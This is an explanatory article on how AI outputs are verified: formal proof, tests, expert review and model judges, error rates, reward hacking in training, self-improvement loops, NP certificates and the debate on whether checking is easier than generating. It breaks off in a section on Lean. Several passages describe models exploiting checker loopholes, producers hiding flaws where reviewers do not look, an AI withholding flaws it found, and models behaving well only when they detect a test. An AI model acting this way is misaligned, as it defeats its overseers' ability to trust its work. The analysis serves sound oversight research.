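# Verifying AI outputs: formal proof, testing, expert review and proxy checks, and what each can support

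## What it means to verify an AI output

Verifying an AI output, such as an answer, a computer program or a proof, means checking whether it meets a stated requirement. Most of the systems considered here are language models. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text and builds its output by drawing one fragment after another, a process called sampling. Because sampling is random, the same request can yield a correct program on one attempt and a broken one on the next, and the two may look equally well made. Anyone who wants to rely on the output therefore needs a way to check it. The check might be a formal proof that a computer can inspect, a suite of tests, an expert's judgment, or a signal that is easier to obtain and tends to go along with quality, such as a second model's assessment.

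How much an error in a check matters depends on how the verdict is used. A rare error does little harm when a person checks a single answer. The same error can decide the result when a computer generates thousands of candidates and keeps whichever one passes, or when training adjusts a model toward whatever the check rewards. The central question about verification is what happens when search or training selects for outputs that pass an imperfect check.

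### Verifiers, specifications and errors

A verifier is any procedure that takes a task x and an output y and returns a verdict V(x, y), which may be "accept", "reject" or a score. The standard for judging the verifier is a specification, the stated condition an output must meet. One can write this condition as a relation R(x, y) that holds exactly when y is acceptable for x.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts an output that fails the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that meets it. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, calls the formal version of soundness "task-relative soundness". A verifier that is sound for one specification is not guaranteed to be sound for another.

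Most checks in practice are neither sound nor complete, so the useful quantities are two error rates. The false-accept rate a is the share of wrong outputs the verifier accepts. The false-reject rate b is the share of right outputs it rejects. These rates alone do not settle how far to trust an accepted output, because the answer also depends on the share p of right outputs among those that reach the check:

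share of accepted outputs that are right = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of right ones. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are right, it accepts 810 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so more than 99% of what it accepts is right. If the task is hard and only 10 of 1,000 are right, the same verifier accepts 9 right ones and about 50 wrong ones, so only about 15% of what it accepts is right.

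False rejects get less attention than false accepts, but they are easy to produce. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests that people wrote by working backwards from their own solution, so any other correct approach fails. Some check for a particular software library that the task never mentioned.

Sources use the vocabulary differently. *Towards Next Generation Post-training Paradigm of Foundation Models via Verifier Engineering* (2024) counts code interpreters, reward models, rules and humans all as verifiers, which is the broad sense adopted above. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reserve the word for evaluators with soundness guarantees and call the rest judges. The slides of TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, from the field of automatic theorem proving, swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete". They treat the verifier as a fault-finder, so a "complete"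 one finds every fault and a "sound" one finds only real faults.

### One sorting program, four checks

Suppose someone asks a language model for a program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. The specification must require both that the output is in order and that it is a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of 77 classical algorithms for testing whether models can write provably correct code, notes that any sorted list would meet the specification without the permutation requirement. A program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 would then pass.

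For a machine-checked proof, the model writes the program and a formal proof that it meets the specification on every possible list, and a proof checker checks the proof. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) built an experimental programming language, Djinnlang, that works this way. The programmer writes only the specification, a model supplies the code and the proof, and the checker of an existing verification language, Dafny, accepts or rejects them. Nobody needs to read the code or trust the model, but people still have to trust the checking software and the specification, and the specification leaves things out. Djinnlang's guarantee doesn't cover running time, for example. Zhao and colleagues point out that bubble sort, a simple method, and merge sort, a much faster one, satisfy the same sorting specification. On a million numbers, bubble sort can take some 500 billion comparisons, while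 merge sort takes about 20 million. A proven bubble sort could therefore be too slow for a client to use because of the specification gap, which is the difference between the stated condition and the intended one.

In Zhao and colleagues' trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote Dafny code that the checker accepted for 55.8% of the problems. The figure fell to 40.3% after a second model screened out accepted programs that it judged not to implement the requested algorithm. Some of these programs used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Others exploited loopholes, such as telling the checker to assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. The lower figure is approximate because it depends on the second model's judgment.

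A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Tests for a sorting program might check that 3, 1, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3, that an empty list stays empty, and that repeated numbers are kept. These tests run in milliseconds, but a program that fails only on lists of more than 10,000 numbers will pass every test that uses shorter ones. Who wrote the tests also matters. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) observes that developers rarely write tests before they prompt a model for code, so the model tends to generate both, and the tests are then no longer independent evidence. If the model misread "ascending" as "descending", its tests may well contain the same mistake.

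An expert who reads the program can notice problems that nobody thought to test or specify, such as a wasteful algorithm. But experts also miss things, as they did with the sorting program TimSort. TimSort cuts a list into stretches that are already sorted, keeps a record of their lengths, and merges the stretches step by step. It requires each recorded length to exceed the sum of the next two. Comments in the Java version indicated that one routine restored this rule across the whole record after every new entry. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, set out to prove the program correct and found that the routine checks only the last few entries. Given the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, it merges 25 and 20 into 45 and stops. This breaks the rule, because 120 is now followed by 80 and 45, which add up to 125. On a suitably arranged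 list of 67,108,864 elements, the program runs out of the space set aside for the record and crashes.

De Gouw and de Boer put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that used TimSort "well into the billions". An earlier fault in the same mechanism had already been repaired, and the maintainers had listed it as fixed.

The remaining option is to ask another language model whether the program is correct. This costs almost nothing and works for any program in any language, but it offers no guarantee, and asking again helps less than one might expect. Lu analyses a randomised check that, for any given output, returns one of the two verdicts with probability at least 2/3. A majority vote over N independent runs then differs from that verdict with probability at most e^(−N/18), which is under 0.4% for 101 runs. However, voting removes only random error. If the check favours the wrong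 verdict on some program, more runs make that verdict more likely to win the vote. Repeated calls to one model are also seldom independent, and Lu stresses that agreement among them does not establish that a learned judge (a trained or prompted model that scores outputs) is sound.

### Exact for one property, a proxy for another

The same check can give an exact answer to one question and only evidence on another. A test suite shows exactly whether a program passes those tests, but gives only evidence about whether the program is correct. A proof, likewise, is exact only for the property it proves. After repairing TimSort, de Gouw and colleagues proved by machine that the new version always finishes without crashing. They did not prove that its output is in order or that it is a permutation of the input, both of which a correct sort requires.

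*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) reports a similar split in autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Automatic checks of whether a translation is well formed will pass a well-formed translation even if its meaning has changed, and because they return the same verdict every time, that verdict is easily mistaken for a correct one.

Proxy verification means checking a signal that correlates with the wanted property and is easier to measure, instead of checking the property itself. Whether a check counts as a proxy therefore depends on the claim it is meant to support.

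Easy verification means that a cheap, automatic check settles, or nearly settles, whether an output meets the specification. Here it helps to be precise about what the output is. If the model returns a single sorted list, a few lines of code can confirm both clauses of the specification outright. If it returns a sorting program, the claim covers infinitely many lists, and no finite set of runs confirms it. Hard verification means that a trustworthy verdict needs scarce expertise, a long delay or a costly experiment, or that people cannot agree on one. The AI researcher Jason Wei offers the example of a new diet, which someone can propose in a sentence and which would take years to evaluate in a general population. (In many tasks the imbalance runs the other way, and checking costs far less than solving.)

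The terms are convenient labels for tasks that don't divide neatly into categories. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that "hard to verify" is no more a natural category than "birds that are not ravens". One reply to it argues for separating tasks that are hard only because checking them takes a lot of resources, on the grounds that AI will probably automate these much sooner than the others. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), which grades mathematical claims on a "trust spectrum", uses "hard verification" to mean machine-checked proof, which is close to the opposite of the sense given above.

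### Strength and cost

A check that takes more work does not always give a stronger guarantee. A compiler's type check, which confirms that a program never tries to add a number to a word, takes seconds and is very dependable, but it shows almost nothing about whether the program sorts correctly. The proof about TimSort took more than two million inference steps, according to CWI, the Amsterdam research institute where de Gouw worked. The software found over 99% of the steps automatically, but human experts had to supply the rest. A specialist can spend days reading the code carefully and still miss the flaw that the proof attempt exposed. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and solutions can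 be ranked. A task can have fast checks without verdicts that track quality closely, or the reverse.

Proof tools can also involve a trade-off between how easy they are to trust and how often a model succeeds with them. Dafny relies on a large automatic solver with a known history of bugs for much of its reasoning, while the proof assistant Lean relies on a small core program that is far easier to trust. In trials by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate after screening was 40.3% in Dafny and 7.8% in Lean.

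Published rankings of checks use a single scale, on which human expert review is especially hard to place. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) lists eight tiers of verification signal, from proof assistants down to a model's own judgment, and puts human-expert judgment sixth, below tests, physical experiments and source-checking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts human review in the last row of a table that it describes as ordered by reliability, and labels it the "gold standard". Both placements are defensible, because an expert is less consistent than a compiler but can judge whether the program is what the client needed, which a compiler cannot do.

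The most useful ordering for what follows comes from Chen and colleagues' survey of 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves. It has four levels, from most to least reliable. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers and type systems, are first because they are sound by construction. Execution feedback from tests, compilers and benchmarks is second. It is reliable but incomplete, meaning that an output can pass and still be incorrect. Learned judges are third and are limited by their own competence. Intrinsic signals, which are scores a model derives from itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its own answers, are last. The more reliable signals cover a narrower range of tasks.

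Chen and colleagues report that the self-improvement that researchers have demonstrated follows this order, but they call this "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". Their caution is warranted because a single annotator classified the papers, and 74% of the papers date from 2026, so few have had time to be replicated. Tasks whose outputs can be formally proved correct also differ in other ways from tasks whose outputs can only be judged by opinion, so some of the difference in progress may come from the tasks rather than the checks.

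### What the verdict is for

A verdict can serve four purposes, and each puts more optimisation pressure on the verifier than the one before. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects outputs for a high score.

The least demanding use of a verifier is to decide whether to accept a single output. For example, a model writes one sorting program, the verifier passes it, and someone installs it. Nothing has searched for a program that the verifier would wrongly pass, so the verifier's ordinary error rates are a fair guide, provided somebody measured them on similar programs.

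Selecting among many outputs demands more of a verifier than checking one. Suppose the model cannot solve the task, so every attempt is wrong. If the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will pass and the search will return a wrong answer. Drawing new candidates is therefore quite different from repeating a check on the same candidate, a distinction Lu also makes. If the verifier makes no errors, this risk disappears and extra search only takes more effort. Lu shows this with small logic programs whose checker tries every possible input. At the largest size, proposing candidates blindly took an average of 1,094 checker calls, while a search that learned from each failed case took about 10. Both methods reached all 2,187 solvable targets.

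A check comes under even more pressure when its verdict is used as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives numerical rewards, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check supplies the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives two examples. Asked for the sum of the primes below 20, a model receives a reward of 1 if the answer extracted from its text is 77, and 0 otherwise. Asked for a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, it receives the reward if the program passes a few tests. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, shifts the model toward the correct ones, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. A request to explain an economic concept has no single right answer, so a learned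 reward model usually has to score the response.

Lambert recalls that the group behind the term "verifiable rewards" first planned to call them "ground truth" rewards. They chose "verifiable" because code can have many correct solutions and needs only a function that checks them. The term also fits because the reward depends on whether an output passes the check, even if the output is wrong. If a program can pass sorting tests without sorting, training makes such programs more common. This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Chen and colleagues note that the same scoring signal can often be used either to rank finished answers or to train the model that produces them.

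The most demanding use of verification is approving a system's changes to itself. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system produces changes to its outputs, training data, code or successor, and keeps the ones a verifier approves. For example, the model might now rewrite the software it uses to produce sorting programs, with a test suite deciding whether the new version replaces the old. A mistaken approval would then affect more than one program, because the flawed version becomes part of the system that writes the next proposal. If the system is also allowed to edit its tests, the standard for approval can change along with the software being tested.

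To decide whether a new version of a system should replace the old one, Lu asks for more evidence than a sound check of individual answers. A higher score does not show that the new version will do better in deployment. One sufficient procedure compares the two versions on fresh tests at each round, limits the chance of wrongly selecting a new version at any point in the run, and makes a separately justified allowance for the difference between test conditions and real use.

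## When checking is easier than solving, and when it is not

Search, training and self-improvement all require many checks, so they work best on tasks where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it. Not all tasks are like this, and the difference is easiest to see in puzzles and calculations, where one can state exactly what counts as a solution.

### Certificates and the class NP

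Solving a Sudoku puzzle means completing a partly filled 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. This can take many false starts. Checking a finished grid means looking through 27 groups of nine cells and confirming that the original clues are still in place. On larger grids, the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the worst-case time of every known solving method grows far faster.

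The finished grid is a certificate, meaning extra information that lets someone confirm a "yes" answer quickly. In this case the question is whether the puzzle has a solution. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have such certificates. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checking procedure V and a polynomial p such that, for every instance x:

the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some certificate y, of length at most p(|x|), makes V(x, y) accept

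Here |x| is the length of x. V must finish in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of |x|, such as its square or cube. V is also sound, meaning that no certificate can make it accept when the true answer is "no".

The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, that would mean some questions whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly.

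Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, uses factoring as an example of a problem that is much harder to solve than to check. Given only the product of two 1,000-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Internet security relies on this difference. Cook applies the same reasoning to generative AI, arguing that its unreliability matters less where checking is far easier than generating.

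Even when a "yes" answer has a short certificate, a "no" answer may not. A finished grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that would always prove that a large puzzle has none. Claims that a solution is the best possible are hard to check for the same reason, because they mean that no better solution exists.

Some claims that a solution is optimal have short certificates. Suppose a bakery can bake four trays in all, has sugar for only two trays of cakes, and earns 3 on a tray of cakes and 2 on a tray of bread. Baking two trays of each earns 10. If x is the number of trays of cakes and y the number of trays of bread, the profit is 3x + 2y, the oven limit is x + y ≤ 4, and the sugar limit is x ≤ 2. Adding twice the oven limit to the sugar limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, so no plan can earn more than 10. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate,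 and a reader can check it with simple arithmetic. But nobody knows a certificate that is always short for proving that a route through a list of cities is the shortest.

### Where the advantage shrinks or reverses

Wei gives adding two 900-digit numbers as an example of a task that takes about as much work to check as to solve. The addition needs about 900 single-digit steps, and a checker also has to look at every digit, because changing any one of them would change the answer. Wei's other example is some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own.

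Checking a sum takes as much work as doing it again, but it is still easy because a calculator can do it, as Yang (2026) points out in *LLM's Verification Problem*. Conversely, checking can be much easier than solving and still be slow and expensive, for example if a mathematician spends ten years finding a proof and a colleague spends one year checking it.

Checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei cites Brandolini's law, the saying that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A language model can write an essay with 40 factual claims in under a minute. If each claim takes five minutes to look up, checking them all takes more than three hours. Yang suggests clicking on a web address that a model supplies to see whether it is real. This takes a second but only shows that the page exists, and someone still has to read the page to see whether it supports the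 claim.

Observing a diet's health effects over ten years takes ten years, however many people work on it. More staff can speed up fact-checking, because 40 people can each check one of 40 claims.

Work done in advance can make checking easier. Wei's main example is an answer key. Suppose an expert needs two hours to solve a competition problem, and judging one attempt without the answer would take ten minutes. With the key, a computer can compare an attempt's final answer almost instantly. After 12 attempts, the key has saved the two hours it took to produce, and a training run may produce thousands of attempts at the same problem. A good set of test cases also makes it faster to check solutions to a programming exercise.

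However, an answer key checks only the final answer, not the reasoning. Any mistake in the key affects every later verdict, and nobody can write a key for a problem that nobody has solved. Some questions also have too many right answers to list. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch football player, where a list of famous players would help but often wouldn't be enough. A checker that relied on the list alone would reject any lesser-known player.

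### Is verification easier in general?

Whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems depends partly on whether checking the work takes less effort than doing it. In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the principle that checking is generally easier. He argues that the principle seems plausible because of problems in NP, a class that includes only problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Those problems therefore support only the much weaker claim that verification is easier than generation when verification is easy.

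Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. A single line that prints "hello" will do. But no single procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

In 1936, Alan Turing gave the classic argument that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. In modern terms, suppose a procedure H could do this. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops forever if H reports that D halts, and halts if H reports that D runs forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such procedure exists.

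The proof rules out one procedure that works for every program, but many particular programs are easy to judge. A verifier that accepts only programs with no loops and no routines that call themselves would be sound and very fast, and it would accept the "hello" program. Other programs are as hard to judge as open questions in mathematics. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It would halt only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, is false.

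In Wentworth's example, the producer can choose a simple program, but the verifier has to handle whatever arrives. One commenter replied that this matters only in borderline cases, and compared the task to making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. The producer can just make a 12-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but a customer who receives one can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who receives an obscure program can ask for one that obviously halts. Such a customer is using a sound but incomplete verifier, and a cooperative producer loses little by it.

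A second reply is a formal argument for the principle. If some method A can answer every instance of a question, a verifier can ignore the certificate, run A and report the result, so verification is no harder than solving. This is correct for questions that someone else has posed, but it doesn't cover the halting example, where "generation" means picking a program of one's own. It also works only if the verifier has A and the resources to run it, which may not be true of a person checking the work of a more capable system.

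### When the producer is trying to pass

Wentworth replied to the sand-pile argument that some producers look for cases that will fool the verifier. A customer sends back a program only if they notice that it is obscure, so a hostile producer would write one that seems to halt but doesn't.

Concealment also makes ordinary error rates a poor guide. Suppose a reviewer can read only 100 of a program's 1,000 routines. If an accidental flaw is equally likely to be in any of them, the reviewer has a 10% chance of reading the faulty one. If the producer knows which 100 the reviewer will read and hides a flaw elsewhere, the chance is zero. Choosing the routines at random after the producer has finished restores the 10% chance. Training that rewards accepted programs can also favour flaws in routines that reviewers don't read, even if nobody intends it.

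Much of the exchange used software security as its test case. Wentworth holds that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. The commenter with the sand pile agreed about arbitrary software, but pointed out that a correct report of a flaw is quite easy to confirm, because the person reporting it can demonstrate it by attacking the system. The attack is a certificate that the software is insecure, and people could use AI systems to search for such certificates. Proposals for debate between models, in which one system looks for faults in another's answer, rely on the same asymmetry.

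Another participant objected that this never provides the assurance people want. An AI system reports a flaw, someone repairs it, the system reports another, and eventually the reports stop. That might be because the software is secure, because the system cannot find the remaining flaws, or because it is withholding them. There is no certificate showing that no flaws remain, just as there was none for the Sudoku with no solution.

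The participants also disagreed about how often a flaw stays hard to recognise after someone points it out. Wentworth argued that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so having seen few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at contests for writing obscure code and at the unreliability of juries. His opponent had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide harmful behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once someone explained them. A third commenter doubted the comparison with juries, because jurors may misunderstand or ignore the standard they are meant to apply. The contest is better evidence than the juries, but it involves short programs by human authors, so it provides little evidence about larger systems or more capable adversaries.

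Much of the remaining disagreement is about how reliable a check must be. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. His opponent replied that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That may be enough when a contractor who is caught loses money and reputation. It is much less reassuring when a single missed flaw would be disastrous, or when the producer can keep trying until a flawed submission gets through.

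### Rice's theorem and supplied proofs

The halting problem is one case of a broader result, Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

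No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it correctly sorts every list. Suppose a procedure S could. To find out whether some unrelated program q halts, we could write a new program that first runs q and then sorts its own input. The new program sorts correctly if q halts and never returns anything if q runs forever. Applying S to the new program would therefore tell us whether q halts, and no procedure can do that for every q.

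Several useful checks remain possible despite the theorem. A computer can inspect a program's text to see whether it contains a loop, and can run the program to see whether it sorts ten particular lists within one second. If the producer also supplies a proof that the program sorts every list, the verifier only has to confirm that each step of the finite proof follows from earlier steps by permitted rules, which a proof checker can do mechanically.

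Any sound proof system is incomplete in that it leaves some correct sorting programs without a proof, so a verifier that requires proofs will sometimes reject correct work. A producer can usually avoid this by writing a program that is easier to prove correct.

Several commenters objected to the halting example, arguing that "verify" should mean checking a solution together with its supporting argument, and that a verifier can reject any argument that is too hard to follow. Another commenter thought semiprimes, which are products of exactly two primes, were a better example of something easy to produce and hard to verify. Anyone can make a large semiprime by multiplying two primes, but there is no known way to recognise one from the product alone without factoring it. The check becomes easy if the producer also supplies the two primes as a certificate.

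If the proof rules and the checking software are sound, requiring a proof also prevents even a determined hostile producer from getting approval for a program that violates the formal specification. The producer can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

### Verifier's law

How easy a task is to check also affects how well AI systems learn to do it. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

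He reasons that training needs many informative verdicts, and that each of his five properties helps supply them. Agreement on what a good solution is gives training a stable target. If a check takes one second and 1,000 checks can run at once, a day provides more than 86 million verdicts, while a two-year diet trial provides one result at the end. Low noise means the verdicts point toward better solutions. Being able to rank solutions lets a model learn from an attempt only slightly better than the last, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives the same result for a near miss and a hopeless guess.

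AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a sophisticated form of guess-and-check, works on problems with all five properties. One is to find the smallest hexagon that can contain 11 hexagons of side 1. A computer can quickly confirm that an arrangement fits, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Wei notes that the system can specialise entirely in one such problem. The usual concern that a model will fail on new examples doesn't apply, because the training problem is the one researchers want solved.

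In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that a task suits training through practice if it is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each one). The last two conditions overlap with Wei's list, but resettability is a feature of the task and not of the check. For example, a company can measure its sales precisely but still be unable to launch the same product twice under the same conditions. Karpathy contrasts this approach with older software, which automated tasks that people could specify as step-by-step instructions.

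Part of the law is close to true by definition. Wei equates being able to verify solutions with being able to build a reinforcement learning environment. If reinforcement learning consists of raising a score, it cannot directly train a system for a task that has no usable score. The law therefore also applies to whatever the check measures. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include increasing the time people spend watching videos, which a system can learn to do whether or not the viewers benefit.

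The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* describes an older case from image recognition. Neural networks learned to classify photographs from millions of human labels. When researchers tested one such network on static in 2015, it labelled the noise "robin" with more than 99.5% confidence. The network could classify labelled photographs successfully but had not learned to recognise when a picture showed nothing.

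The claim that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify is hard to test because "possible" is ambiguous. Cook's example is factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer, and computers can check any number of guesses quickly and without error. The task lacks only a way to rank guesses, because a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was. Wei's remedy for pass-or-fail scores is to average over many examples, which here could mean scoring a system on the share of numbers it factors in a set that runs from small to very large. If "possible" means only that an answer exists, the claim implies that AI will break widely used encryption. If it means that a practical method exists, a defender can explain any failure by saying that there is no such method.

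Wei's forecast is easier to refute. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem that has all five properties. It would count against his forecast if well-funded AI systems failed at such a problem for years and people then solved it by ordinary means. Karpathy's claim that AI improves quickly at verifiable tasks while lagging at creative and strategic ones is also testable.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also notes that virtually all popular benchmarks have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would struggle to become popular. Because the evidence comes almost entirely from verifiable tasks, it cannot show that AI improves more slowly on less verifiable ones. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* makes a related criticism of HCAST, a set of software tasks used to measure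 AI progress. It argues that all existing evaluations include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, and that long software projects contain more such tasks.

*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a small test in which 12 models, spanning three years of progress, tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The results improved steadily, but grading them only as "useful" or "not useful" would have made the ability seem to appear suddenly. The oldest models' work was too far from correct for any check to score, so the task would have seemed unverifiable at the time. A single task cannot refute the law, but this one suggests that how verifiable a task looks depends partly on the models attempting it. The improvement may also have come from training on other tasks, and how far such skills carry over is a separate question.

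A better test would be to take tasks of similar difficulty, build good automatic checks for half of them, and give both halves the same training effort. If both halves improved equally, that would be evidence against the law. Comparing coding with business strategy cannot settle whether the law holds, because the two differ in many other ways, including how much written material models can learn from.

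### Why some tasks are hard to check

Wentworth's follow-up post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, claims that most real-world problems lie outside NP. It contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who by Wentworth's account thinks verification is generally easy. One of Wentworth's examples is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He could not check even a supposed mathematical proof that a certain model is best, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right.

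A commenter replied that the refrigerator is not a computational problem. Counting how many settings of 100 true-or-false switches satisfy a logical formula is a well-defined problem, and one could in principle solve it by trying all 2^100 settings, although that would take far too long. Nobody can describe even a slow method for the refrigerator. The objection is fair. A problem can be hard to verify because the goal is unclear or because the calculation would take too long, and more computing power would help only with the calculation.

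Wentworth also predicts that research into almost any object in his house would show it to be worse than it should be, in ways he hadn't noticed when buying it. Another commenter reported that learning about popular products mostly turned up good design decisions. Wentworth thinks the question could be tested, but only with a lot of work, and neither of them offers measurements. If he is right, checking is often inadequate, but it may still be easier than making the thing. A buyer may find it easier to notice that a chair is uncomfortable than to build a better one.

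Six causes account for most of the difficulty, and each calls for something different.

The simplest reason checking can be hard is that it takes a lot of work. Wentworth describes receiving a large piece of code from a contractor and wanting to know whether it does what he asked. Formal verification could help in principle, but he expects that specifying what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code. Money and better tools can reduce this kind of difficulty, and random sampling can reduce it further where an occasional error is tolerable.

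Spending more money helps less when checking an answer requires waiting. Checking a forecast of next year's sales takes no expertise, but it can't be done until the year is over. Until then, people have to rely on early signs that may mislead them. Some questions may never be settled, such as whether a research programme rests on a sound idea, because experts can go on disagreeing long after the work is finished.

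When checking an output takes rare expertise, few outputs can be checked. The Straits Times gives the example of engineering calculations that look fine but describe a building that would collapse in the first storm. AI assistance might let less specialised reviewers find such errors, but it is hard to measure whether it helps. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike says a good test needs realistic tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided but for which somebody knows the right answer. These requirements conflict, because a task with a known answer is usually one that somebody could evaluate.

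Hiring more experts cannot resolve a dispute about the standard for judging an output. Two art critics may agree on every visible feature of a picture in the style of Edward Hopper and still disagree about whether it is good. A panel can report its average opinion or how much its members disagree, but the average is a correct verdict only if people have agreed to use it as the standard.

Sometimes the evidence needed to check work doesn't exist or can't be observed. Wentworth imagines a project in which 100 workers each make one part, and the product fails if any part is faulty. If each part independently has a 1% chance of being faulty, the product works only about 37% of the time. When it fails, the probability that a particular worker's part was faulty rises from 1% to 1.6%, so even a clear failure is very weak evidence about that person's work. Similarly, a published paper may not contain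 enough information for a reader to tell whether its result is correct.

The last cause is deception, which can defeat a check that works well on honest outputs. It combines easily with the other causes, because a producer who wants to hide a flaw will put it where inspection takes a lot of work or where few people know enough to recognise it.

In *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*, the economist Robin Hanson lists factors that affect how easy academic work is to judge, including fast feedback, replication, measurement, dependence on values, and sources with an incentive to deceive. He adds that researchers and their funders may badly want a claim to be true, which makes it harder to judge. Hanson thinks that more important tasks are often harder to judge. Organisations usually cope by testing people on work that is easier to judge and promoting those who do well. Such a track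 record is a proxy, useful only to the extent that success on the easier work predicts success on the harder work.

The claim that an AI model is safe is hard to check for six reasons. Thorough testing is expensive and needs specialists, some harms would appear only after long use, and people disagree about which risks are acceptable. Nobody can observe every situation the model will meet. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could produce the same test results as a safe one.

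| Task | Main cause of difficulty | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem stated in a formal language | None, once the producer supplies a formal proof | Proof checker |
| Factoring a large number | None | Multiply the factors and test that each is prime |
| Answering a competition mathematics problem | Cost, until someone has solved it | Answer key |
| Writing an ordinary business program | Cost, and sometimes an unclear goal | Tests, code review and trial use |
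| Writing a factual essay | Cost | Trace each claim, or a random sample, to its source |
| Calculating whether a building will stand | Rare expertise | Independent calculation by a qualified engineer |
| Showing that software has no security flaw | Cost and deception | Proof of specific properties, plus attacks by specialists |
| Showing that a diet improves health | Delay and cost | Long randomised trial |
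| Judging the result of a biology paper | Evidence missing from the paper, and cost | Independent replication |
| Making a picture in a given artist's style | Disputed standard | Panel of judges, with their disagreement reported |
| Giving strategic advice to a company | Delay, and no way to observe the alternative | Expert review, then comparison of predictions with results |
| Showing that an AI model is safe | All six causes | Adversarial testing, expert inspection and monitoring in use, none of them conclusive |

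## Formal proof and the specification it depends on

Proof assistants are programs that people use to write formal proofs and check every step. Lean, one such program, began at Microsoft in the early 2010s as a tool for verifying software, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and soon spread to mathematics. Its users maintain Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

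### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Lean treats mathematical statements as types and proofs as programs, an idea logicians call the Curry–Howard correspondence. In programming, a type is a kind of value. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "natural number to natural number". In Lean, a proof of a statement is a value whose type is that statement, so checking the proof means checking that the value has the type its author claims, as compilers do with ordinary programs.

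A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof of "if p then q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof that something holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof for that n. The statement False is a type with no values, so it should have no proof.

Here is a short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
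  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line states that, for any two propositions p and q and a proof h that both are true, "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof, which splits h into its two parts and recombines them in the opposite order.

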